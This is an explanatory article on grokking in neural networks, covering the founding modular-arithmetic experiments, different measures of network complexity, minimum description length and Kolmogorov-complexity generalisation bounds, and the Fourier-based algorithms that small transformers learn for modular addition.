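# Grokking as evidence that generalising knowledge is stored more compactly

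## What grokking is and what it is said to show

Grokking is a delayed form of learning in neural networks. A network trains on a fixed set of examples until it answers nearly all of them correctly, but it still fails on examples it has not seen. After much more training on the same examples, it begins to get the unseen ones right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *Grokking* and named it after a verb the novelist Robert Heinlein coined for understanding something completely. In several later experiments, the network was simpler, by one measure or another, after it had learned the rule behind the examples than when it had only memorised them. Many researchers see this as evidence that knowledge which generalises takes up less room in a network than knowledge of single cases.

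A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one unit of the network to the next. The rest are biases, constants that a unit adds to its input. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers. It uses only some of the available examples, the training set. Researchers hold back the rest as a test set, to check whether the network can handle examples it was not trained on. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines overfitting as matching the training data so closely that the model fails on new data, and regularisation as any mechanism that reduces overfitting. Weight decay, the form of regularisation that matters most here, shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so a parameter stays large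 only if lowering the loss keeps pushing it away from zero.

Engineers usually stop training once the test loss starts to rise, because that rise marks the start of overfitting. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a member of the team at OpenAI went on vacation and forgot to stop a run, so training continued past this point and the network became accurate on data it hadn't been trained on.

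### The founding experiment

Power and colleagues trained networks to fill in the blanks in a table of results for a binary operation, a rule that takes two items *a* and *b* and returns a third, *c*. Many of the operations were arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 95 + 5 gives 3. Others combined permutations of five objects, of which there are 120. The researchers gave the network each item as an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4, or that the symbols stood for numbers at all, so anything the network learned about them had to come from the table's entries.

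The network was a small transformer, the architecture that also underlies large language models. It had two layers and about 400,000 parameters, not counting those that represent the symbols. In the best-known run, the operation was division modulo 97. The table for this operation has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, and half of them went into the training set, so the network had more than eighty parameters for each training example. Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose until about step 100,000 and took close to 1,000,000 steps to reach the same level.

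Power and colleagues used weight decay in most of their experiments but switched it off in this run to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. Explicitly shrinking the parameters is therefore not strictly necessary for grokking, although it helps a great deal. On the permutation task, weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the other adjustments they tried.

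The delay depends steeply on how much of the table is in the training set. For the permutation task, when the training set held between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the median time to 99 per cent test accuracy by 40 to 50 per cent. Five such cuts would multiply the time by between five and eight. The time needed to fit the training set hardly changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Ordinarily a network trained on less data ends up less accurate, but here, within a certain range, it ended up just as accurate much later. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together, with little delay. On some tables, such as the one for *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the network never generalised within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95 per cent of the entries.

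Power and colleagues tested whether the network found the rule because it lacked the room to memorise. They gave up to 3,000 of the training equations wrong answers, drawn at random from other equations. Every run still reached 100 per cent accuracy on the corrupted training set, at about the same point in training as before. Up to 1,000 wrong answers did little harm to generalisation. The network had room to store the table and many exceptions, so a shortage of parameters cannot explain why it went on to learn the rule.

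Others have since reproduced grokking many times, with some warnings about how fragile it is. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain stack of layers without a transformer's attention mechanism, on 20 per cent of the 9,409 sums modulo 97. One run fitted its training set by step 1,000 and passed 99 per cent test accuracy at step 33,000. Across five random starting points, the delay ranged from 20,000 to 210,000 steps, and one network had still not generalised when they stopped it at 400,000. A version with four layers instead of two failed all five times. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand models on a simpler task. As they increased weight decay, the networks went from never ceasing to overfit, to grokking, to learning the rule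 straight away, and finally to learning nothing. Grokking is useful as evidence because, within this middle band of settings, networks memorise first and generalise later, so a researcher can examine each in turn.

### The claim

The argument from these experiments to a statement about knowledge has three steps.

1. In grokking, one and the same network passes from a memorising solution, parameter values that give the right answers by storing the training examples one by one, to a generalising solution, parameter values that compute the underlying rule.
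2. By some measure, the generalising solution is smaller.
3. Therefore knowledge that generalises takes up less of a network than knowledge that does not.

*Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) found that several seemingly independent explanations of grokking share the idea that the memorising solution comes first because it is easier to learn, and the generalising solution emerges later because it is more efficient. Neel Nanda, who analysed a network that had learned modular addition, told Quanta Magazine that "generalization is simpler for the same [level of] performance". *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) stated the idea in bits, with a network's complexity rising while it memorises and falling as it generalises. In the paper's experiments, networks without regularisation stayed complex and never generalised. Theory gives some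 reason to expect the generalising solution to be simpler, since a rule can take fewer bits to write down than a table of answers.

Grokking is attractive as evidence because a single network goes from memorising to generalising while its architecture, size and training data stay fixed and its accuracy on the training set barely changes. If two different networks differ in complexity, the difference could come from their architecture, size or data. Pearce and colleagues built a task in which the change is easy to see in the weights. Their network received strings of thirty 1s and 0s and had to tell whether the first three digits contained an odd number of 1s. The other twenty-seven digits were noise. It trained on 1,200 strings. While the network was memorising, it had large weights on all thirty inputs, because any digit can help to tell one stored string from another. As it came to generalise,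 the weights on the twenty-seven irrelevant digits shrank to almost nothing.

But Pearce and colleagues built a short rule into this task, and the same is true of modular arithmetic. The third step needs the further premise that other useful knowledge also has short descriptions that a network can learn. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory of neural networks, warned in Quanta Magazine that modular arithmetic is "a drop in the ocean" of the tasks that networks now perform.

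The claim about storage requires only that the generalising solution ends up smaller than the memorising one. The claim that compactness *causes* generalisation is stronger, and there is evidence against one version of it. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) found that forcing weight matrices into a simpler form from the start did not make grokking happen earlier. The generalising solution could still be the smaller one if the network became more compact only after finding the rule.

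### What "smaller" can mean

The second step leaves the measure open, and the literature offers at least five.

The most common measure is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared parameters. Google's *Overfitting*, a teaching page on penalties of this kind, gives the example of a model with six weights: 0.2, −0.5, 5.0, −1.2, 0.3 and −0.1. Their squares add up to 26.83, so the norm is about 5.2. The single weight of 5.0 accounts for 93 per cent of the sum, so the norm mostly reflects the largest parameters. It is popular in this field because weight decay acts on it directly.

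A second measure is the number of weights in use, which excludes weights that are zero or so close to zero that deleting them changes nothing. A network can have a low norm and still use many weights. A penalty on the squares of the weights pushes them towards zero without making them exactly zero, and it favours several small weights over one large one. If they all receive the same signal, ten weights of 0.1 can have the same effect as one weight of 1, but their norm is only 0.32. On the task with thirty digits, Pearce and colleagues found that this penalty left the network with redundant units, so they penalised the sum of the absolute values instead.

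Effective rank applies to a whole matrix of weights. Such a matrix takes a set of perpendicular directions in its input to a set of perpendicular directions in its output, and stretches each by a factor called a singular value. Mehendale and Chopra divide every singular value by the sum of them all, which gives shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on that add up to 1, and define

effective rank = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

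A matrix whose only nonzero singular values are four equal ones has an effective rank of 4. A matrix with only two, of sizes 9 and 1, has an effective rank of about 1.4, since the second direction contributes little. A matrix can have a low effective rank even if all its entries are large.

The measure closest to the ordinary sense of "compact" is the number of bits that remain after compression. DeMoss and colleagues simplify the parameters as far as they can without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then compress the result with a file compressor and record its size. This size reflects regularities that the norm and the count of weights do not, such as a pattern that repeats across a matrix. It is only an upper limit on the number of bits needed, because a better compressor might produce a smaller file.

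The last of the five concerns how large a volume of neighbouring parameter settings performs nearly as well as the solution itself. Researchers often call a solution flat if this volume is large and sharp if it is small. A flat solution can be described as small because a parameter that can move a long way without harm takes only a few digits to specify. In a preliminary test of this kind, Power and colleagues trained many networks on the permutation task and stopped when about half had generalised. Networks with sharper solutions tended to have lower test accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between sharpness and accuracy.

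The dimension of a network's hidden states does not belong on this list, though discussions of compression often include it, because it is a property of activations. A hidden state is the vector of numbers that the network computes for a particular input, so its dimension depends on the inputs as well as the parameters. If the inputs to a full-rank matrix all lie on one line, its outputs will too, even though the matrix is no simpler. Mehendale and Chopra measure the two separately in their transformer. After grokking, the matrix leading into its MLP block could lose all but about 13 of its 128 directions with almost no loss of test accuracy, while the activations inside the block needed about 17 of 512 directions.

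The five measures can diverge widely, as a toy example shows. The example is a two-layer network without biases, whose units pass positive signals on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying all its weights by ten makes each output a hundred times larger, but the largest output is still the largest, so the network's answers stay the same. Its norm grows tenfold. The number of weights in use does not change, and neither does the effective rank of each matrix, which depends only on the relative sizes of its singular values. The compressed file needs one extra number, the factor of ten, provided that the rounding is also ten times coarser. Every weight can now move ten times as far before any answer changes, so the volume of surrounding settings that give the same answers grows tenfold for each weight, or by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ for a thousand weights. The network has therefore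 become more complex as measured by its norm, but vastly simpler as measured by this volume.

Small weights can also store a lot of information. DeMoss and colleagues treat the capacity of a single parameter as the logarithm of the ratio of its range to its precision. Weight decay narrows the range, but a weight of 0.2173946 still takes more digits to write than a weight of 0.2, even though their norms barely differ.

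Such disagreements also occur in trained networks. Mehendale and Chopra kept training MLPs on addition modulo 97 long after test accuracy reached 100 per cent. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the norm of the first layer rose from 726 to 1,040, while its effective rank fell from 115 to 105. When they repeated this stretch of training with an effective step size a hundred times smaller, the norm fell to 658 and the effective rank rose to 118.

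## Why a rule can need fewer bits than a table of answers

Description length is the measure of a network's size with the closest theoretical tie to generalisation. It is the number of bits needed to write something down, such as a network, a rule or a list of answers. The theory explains when a rule describes the data in fewer bits than a list, and why a short description that fits the training data will probably fit new data too.

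### The minimum description length principle

The principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, treats learning as compression. Suppose a sender and a receiver both hold a list of questions, such as pairs of numbers to add modulo 113, but only the sender has the answers. The sender can first transmit a model *M* that predicts answers from questions, and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the exact answers *D*. The best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest. It minimises

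*H*(*D*|*M*) + *C*(*M*),

where *C*(*M*) is the number of bits that describe the model, and *H*(*D*|*M*) is the number of bits that the answers still take once the receiver has it. As DeMoss and colleagues put it, an extra bit of model is worth paying for if it saves more than one bit of data.

The number of bits needed to store the answers depends on the probabilities that the model assigns to them. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains this link using Kraft's inequality. If no code word is the beginning of another, the code word lengths ℓ satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1, so a code can contain only a few short words. The most efficient code gives an answer of probability *p* a word of about −log₂ *p* bits. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 113 possible answers, each one takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits. An answer with probability one half takes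 1 bit, and a certain one takes none. The usual training loss is this same quantity in different units, so training without regularisation minimises only *H*(*D*|*M*), not *C*(*M*).

DeMoss and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 113, with 20 per cent of the table's 12,769 entries in the training set. Sending those 2,554 answers without a model takes 2,554 × 6.82 ≈ 17,400 bits. If the model is a lookup table of the answers, *H*(*D*|*M*) falls to zero, but *C*(*M*) rises to 17,400 bits because the model contains the whole list, so the message is as long as before.

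The rule is much shorter than the list. In Python it takes 20 characters, `lambda a,b:(a+b)%113`, or 160 bits at eight bits per character. Even with a generous allowance of 500 bits, the rule is about 35 times shorter. Its length is also fixed, whereas the list grows by 6.82 bits with every answer. With the 500-bit allowance, the list is shorter when there are fewer than about 73 answers, and memorising is then the right choice on this principle.

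A rule can need fewer bits than a table even when some training answers don't follow it. Suppose 100 of the training answers were wrong, as in the corrupted training sets of Power and colleagues. The sender could add a list of exceptions, each with a position (11.3 bits) and an answer (6.8 bits). The rule and exceptions together would take about 2,300 bits.

If the answers had no pattern, no rule could store them in far fewer bits than a table. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that when labels are drawn at random, any classifier that fits them appreciably better than guessing will, with high probability, need a description whose length grows in proportion to the number of examples. The 500-bit rule is possible only because sums modulo 113 follow a pattern.

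### Kolmogorov complexity

The 160 bits are the length of one particular program, and a shorter one may exist. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*s*) of a string *s* is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that prints *s*. The complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A string of *N* ones has a complexity of about log₂ *N* bits, since the program contains little more than the number *N* and an instruction to repeat.

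A string of *N* coin tosses almost always has a complexity close to *N*, because there are 2^*N* such strings but fewer than 2^*m* programs shorter than *m* bits. Goldblum and colleagues put the chance that a random string has a description at least *k* bits shorter than the string at no more than 2^(1−*k*), which is less than one in 500 when *k* is 10.

No program can calculate *K* for every string. Running all programs in order of length until one prints *s* doesn't work, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can tell which ones. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) gives this problem, known as the halting problem, as the reason *K* is uncomputable. A short argument rules out every other method. If a routine of 10,000 bits could calculate *K*, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and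 print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would itself be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Any compressed file gives an upper limit on *K*. The file and the software that unpacks it together form a program that prints the original, so *K* cannot exceed the size of the file plus the fixed size of the unpacker. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) applies this to neural networks by using the size of the stored model and treating the architecture and loading code as already known.

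The size of a network's compressed file sets an upper limit on the network's complexity, but no practical method gives a lower limit. An ordinary compressor finds no pattern in the digits of π, for example, even though a short program can print them. A network whose compressed file is large may therefore still be simple.

### Why short descriptions rarely fit by luck

A theorem connects description length to errors on new data. Suppose somebody writes down a rule *h* before seeing any data. Its true error *R*(*h*) is the share of all questions it gets wrong, and its training error *R̂*(*h*) is the share it gets wrong in a sample of *n*. If the sample consists of independent draws, then by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the training error falls short of the true error by *t* or more is at most exp(−2*nt*²). The chance that a bad rule does well on the sample by luck therefore shrinks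 exponentially as the sample grows.

A trained network is different because training selects it using the data. Anyone who tries enough rules will find one that fits by accident, so the guarantee has to cover all rules at once. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues give the proof in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), and Wilson also gives it.

1. Choose a total chance of failure δ, say 5 per cent, and divide it among the rules before seeing the data. Rule *h* receives the fraction 2^(−*K*(*h*)), where *K* counts descriptions of which none is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the fractions add up to at most 1.
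2. For each rule, choose the margin *t* so that exp(−2*nt*²) equals its part of δ. A short rule has a large part and so a narrow margin. The long rules are vastly more numerous, and each has a tiny part and a wide margin.
3. Add up the chances of failure. The total is at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ no rule exceeds its margin, and that includes whichever rule training selects.

Solving for *t* gives

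*R*(*h*) ≤ *R̂*(*h*) + √[ (*K*(*h*) + 2 log *K*(*h*) + log(1/δ)) / 2*n* ].

The term 2 log *K*(*h*) appears because *K* here measures the length of ordinary descriptions, and one such description can be the beginning of another. Each therefore needs a prefix that gives its length, to show where it ends. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes a simple code that uses 2 log *k* + 1 bits to encode a whole number *k*.

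DeMoss and colleagues write the bound in the form above. Lotfi and colleagues, like Wilson, multiply the first *K*(*h*) by log 2, or about 0.693, to convert it from bits to nats, the unit of the natural logarithms in the other terms. The calculation below includes this conversion.

### The bound for addition modulo 113

Here *n* is 2,554, δ is 0.05, and the training error is zero. The table's 17,419 bits come to 12,074 nats. The other two terms add 19.5 and 3.0, for a total of about 12,097. Dividing by 2*n* = 5,108 gives 2.37, and the square root is 1.54. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound is useless.

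Lotfi and colleagues call a bound vacuous if it is no better than random guessing, which in this task has an error rate of 112/113, or about 0.99. The bound falls below that only if the description is shorter than about 7,200 bits.

The 500 bits allowed for the rule come to 347 nats, and the other terms add 12.4 and 3.0. Dividing 362 by 5,108 gives 0.071, and the square root is 0.27. So a 500-bit rule that fits all the training answers is wrong, at this level of confidence, on at most 27 per cent of the whole table. It makes no errors on the fifth that it was fitted to, so up to a third of the unseen entries could still be wrong. The true rule gets none of them wrong, which shows how loose the guarantee is. Still, it separates the rule from the table using nothing but their lengths and their fit to the training data. (The training set contains no entry twice, so the draws are not strictly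 independent, but Hoeffding's inequality also holds for sampling without repetition.)

### From compressible to generalising, but not back

The bound is an upper limit on error. A short description that fits the training data implies a low error, with high probability, but a long one doesn't show whether the error is low or high. For example, the regularised networks of DeMoss and colleagues generalised, yet none of them compressed far enough to give a bound better than guessing. The researchers found this unsurprising because the networks had many parameters and the dataset was small.

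By a rough count, the one-layer transformer trained on addition has about 200,000 weights in its attention and MLP matrices, so a description of 7,200 bits would leave less than a twentieth of a bit for each weight. Measurements of this kind, which a later section describes, can show that a network becomes simpler as it generalises, but not that it becomes simple enough for the theorem to explain why it generalises.

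In practice, the association between compactness and generalisation may be closer than the theorem requires. Yang and colleagues estimated how many bits a model takes to describe without writing down its parameters. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. The sender encodes each block of answers using the network trained so far, and both then train on that block. The regret is the number of extra bits this message takes compared with what the fully trained network would have needed, and it stands in for *C*(*M*). On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small labelled photographs, the regret tracked the generalisation error with correlations above 0.9. This is good evidence of a close association in image classifiers of this kind, but it does not prove the converse of the theorem.

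The forward direction also requires new questions to come from the same distribution as the training questions, so the bound for addition modulo 113 covers only the rest of that table. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, cautions that the 95 per cent applies to the procedure before anyone draws the sample. Concluding afterwards that one particular network probably has a low error takes a further step of reasoning.

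### Short in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in arithmetic modulo 19. Suppose an unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The natural guess is *f*(*x*) = *x*, which takes 0 to 0. But *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) also fits the three observations, and it takes 0 to 9. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, split evenly among the 19 possible values at 0. The first guess looks simpler, but someone could design a language in which the second has the shorter description. Ebtekar and colleagues note that any prior preference among functions amounts to a simplicity bias in some language.

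The theorem holds for any such language chosen before seeing the data. It gives no reason to expect the true rule to be short in that language, which is an empirical question. Goldblum and colleagues offer some evidence. They used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and of tables on varied subjects. In most cases, the compressed labels and the network together took up far fewer bits than the labels sent directly.

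The invariance theorem is the standard reply to worries about the choice of language: a string's complexities in two general-purpose languages differ by at most the length of a translator between them, whatever the string. Wilson puts such a translator at a few kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. But grokking datasets are tiny, and even one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, is sixteen times the allowance for the rule and nearly half the length of the table. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that changing the language can alter the complexity of any given string by any amount.

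Modular addition shows how such extra bits arise. The Python program treats the symbols as the numbers 0 to 112 in a known order. The networks get only arbitrary symbols, so a comparable description would have to include the order. There are 113! possible orders, so specifying one takes another log₂ 113! ≈ 612 bits. This increases the description from 500 bits to 1,112 and raises the bound from 0.27 to 0.39.

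A neural network's architecture can supply the language for describing functions. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) construct a code in which a function takes fewer bits when a larger share of the parameter space computes it to within a set tolerance. A function that occupies a thousandth of the space takes about 10 bits. Flat solutions therefore have short descriptions. Urdshals and colleagues prove that with *n* examples the number of bits needed to describe the model grows roughly as λ log *n*, where λ, the learning coefficient, depends on how fast the share of parameter space shrinks as the tolerance tightens.

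### Short rules in long networks

A network can be much more complex than the function it computes. A network that gets every sum modulo 113 right computes a function with a very short description, even if its parameters are full of random digits left over from initialisation. The bound must use the complexity of the parameters, because nobody can know that the network computes this function without first knowing how it answers the unseen questions, which is what the bound is meant to predict. The claim about storage is also about the parameters, which can take many bits to describe even when the rule they implement is short.

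Shaw and colleagues found a very large gap on the task of telling whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. They tested their transformers on strings unlike those in the training set. They wrote one set of weights by hand, using a compiler that turns programs into transformers. By their measure, these weights took about 870 bits, and they answered every test string correctly. The researchers then trained the same kind of transformer from a random start to minimise description length directly. It fitted the training set perfectly, but its weights took about 2.8 million bits and its test accuracy was 60.4 per cent. The hand-written weights scored far better on the training objective, so the search had failed to find the better solution.

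A network that starts with a compact solution may not keep it. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with a small network that could be described in 139 bits and perfectly predicted strings of *a*s followed by an equal number of *b*s. They then let an evolutionary search alter its structure and weights under different penalties. With a penalty on description length, the network stayed at 139 bits. With a penalty on squared weights, which is closely related to weight decay, it grew to 600 bits, and its test loss was 11.4 per cent above the best possible value. When the search could change only the weights, the squared-weight penalty led to a network of 268 bits, with a test loss within 0.1 per cent of the best possible.

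## How a trained network adds numbers modulo a prime

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113 stores the rule in its weights. They then examined checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved earlier in training, to find out when the rule had formed. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, grokking is the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this method most completely.

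The transformer has one attention layer with four heads, followed by an MLP layer of 512 units. Its input is two numbers, *a* and *b*, and an equals sign. It first replaces each number with its embedding, a list of 128 adjustable values. It outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 candidate answers, and the candidate with the highest score is its answer. Nanda and colleagues trained it with weight decay on 30 per cent of the addition table, using the whole training set at every step.

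### The algorithm

The network adds numbers as angles, much as we add hours on a clock face. It places the numbers 0 to 112 around a circle, with consecutive numbers separated by *k*/113 of a turn, or an angle of *w* = 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* is the frequency. The network adds this way at several frequencies at once.

1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and does the same for *b*.
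2. The attention and MLP layers form the cosine and sine of the sum, using the identities cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. For each candidate *c*, the output weights form cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*))sin(*wc*). They add up the results for all the frequencies to give the logit.

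A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns. This happens at every frequency when *c* equals *a* + *b* or differs from it by a multiple of 113, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 113 from large sums.

The identities in step 2 require multiplying values together, but a layer of weights can only multiply its inputs by constants and add the results. Nanda and colleagues traced some of the products to attention, which multiplies each number's vector by a weight that depends on *a* and *b*. In each head, this weight was close to one half plus the difference between a wave in *a* and the same wave in *b*. This formula explained 97.9 to 99.1 per cent of the weight's variance.

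The arithmetic is easier to follow with a smaller modulus. Take 3 + 5 modulo 7 at frequency 1, where consecutive numbers are 51.4 degrees apart. As (cosine, sine) pairs, 3 becomes (−0.901, 0.434) and 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975). The angle-addition identities give a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of 0.782 for the sum, which is the point for 1, the correct answer. The table shows each candidate's score as more frequencies are added.

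| Frequencies | *c* = 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | **3.00** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its lead over the next-highest is only 0.38. The lead grows to 1.60 with two frequencies and 3.50 with all three, because the waves reinforce each other at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere.

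### Why several frequencies help

A single frequency separates the 113 candidate answers poorly. At frequency 14, the right answer scores 1, but a candidate eight places away scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. Every frequency has such a near miss, since 113 is prime. Adding frequency 35 rules out this candidate, which scores −0.990 at that frequency. However, a candidate sixteen places away scores 0.994 at frequency 14 and 0.962 at frequency 35, so a third frequency is needed.

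The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used waves with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If each wave has a height of 1, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. A single wave would have to be more than 1,500 times as tall as each of these to produce the same lead. Taller waves need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Pearce and colleagues say their own network, which adds modulo 67, uses several frequencies because this lowers the loss without enlarging the weights.

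McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved how many frequencies are enough. If a network adds *m* waves of equal height with randomly chosen frequencies, the right answer leads every other by more than δ*m*, with probability at least ρ, provided that

*m* > (2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

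where *n* is the modulus. For *n* = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 3.9, so four frequencies suffice for a lead of 0.4. Doubling the modulus adds only about 0.6 to this number, although it quadruples the size of the addition table. In five runs that differed only in their random starting points, Nanda and colleagues found between three and five frequencies.

### How the researchers established the algorithm

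Much of the evidence comes from the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the size of each. A list of 113 numbers has 56 possible frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that the trained embedding had appreciable size at only six of them, and that the later layers used five. They called these five the key frequencies.

Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the same five key frequencies *w*, reproduced the map from the 512 MLP units to the logits with an error below 0.55 per cent of its norm. Along each direction, cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) or sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in the units' activity. A weighted sum of five terms of the form cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), one for each frequency, explained 95 per cent of the variance in the logits.

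Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation to test whether the network relies on these waves, since a good fit doesn't prove that it does. The intact network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

- Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm.
- Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent.
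- Removing the ten directions from the activity of the MLP units raised the loss to 5.27. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers gives 4.73.

In the four other runs, removing the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while keeping only those frequencies reduced it to less than a third of its original value. These tests are strong evidence that the waves encode the rule and that the rest of the logits is mostly noise.

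### The rule forms before test accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are quantities that change gradually while accuracy seems constant.

**Restricted loss** is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in *a* + *b* at the key frequencies. It is low once these waves can give the answers by themselves. **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, so they largely survive this removal, but answers that come from the rule do not. A rising excluded loss therefore means the network increasingly relies on the rule, even for examples it has memorised.

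| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | falls | high | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall | flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

For 8,000 steps, the rule was forming while test loss hardly changed, because the memorising parts were still adding noise to the logits for unseen pairs. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies, accuracy improved even before the network had removed that noise. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorising parts. All five runs finished memorising by about step 1,400, but the later phases began and ended at different times.

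Formation and cleanup overlap somewhat. Restricted loss kept falling during cleanup, so the rule was still improving while test accuracy jumped. Similarly, in Pearce and colleagues' network, a group of units at frequency 7 was just settling into its final pattern when test loss improved after a plateau at 45,000 steps.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that training proceeds differently in a two-layer network learning addition modulo 23. Each hidden unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which all grow during memorisation. The frequency that comes to dominate a unit is usually the one that starts out large and with its input and output waves well aligned. The memorising network is thus already a distorted version of the final one. Test loss drops sharply as weight decay removes the other frequencies from each unit, which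 supports the idea of a cleanup. But the parameter norm is still growing at that point, whereas in the transformer it was falling.

Researchers also cannot calculate progress measures of this kind for earlier checkpoints until they have understood the finished network. Nanda and colleagues noted that they had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

### Other ways to solve the same task

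In the algorithm above, often called the Clock, the network multiplies waves in *a* by waves in *b*. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described an alternative that needs no such multiplication. The network averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it, like a topping on a pizza. The direction of this midpoint depends on *a* + *b*, and its distance from the centre is |cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)|. The MLP layer then doubles the angle by using absolute values, since |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. The logit becomes

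|cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. In the example modulo 7, the peak shrinks from 1 to 0.62 for 3 + 5, and to 0.22 for 0 + 3, because 0 and 3 are nearly opposite each other on the circle. Using several frequencies helps here too, because numbers far apart on one circle can be close together on another. In a network that used this algorithm modulo 59, Zhong and colleagues got 32.8 per cent accuracy with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

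Zhong and colleagues found that transformers with strong attention tended towards the Clock and those with weak attention towards the Pizza. Later evidence suggests that the two are less distinct. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and found nearly the same representation in both kinds. Even a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock had the flat disc of midpoints expected of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the pure Clock does not arise naturally.

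This casts doubt on the account of how the layers carry out step 2, but much less on the rest. Both algorithms place numbers on circles and give logits that peak where cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)) does. The removal tests showed which frequencies the network needs, and that conclusion does not depend on where the multiplication happens.

Some networks may use a different method. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers, and between 6 and 12 per cent of their deeper ones, met their strict standard for circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. However, McCracken and colleagues found that waves described the first-layer units well across the transformers and MLPs they trained.

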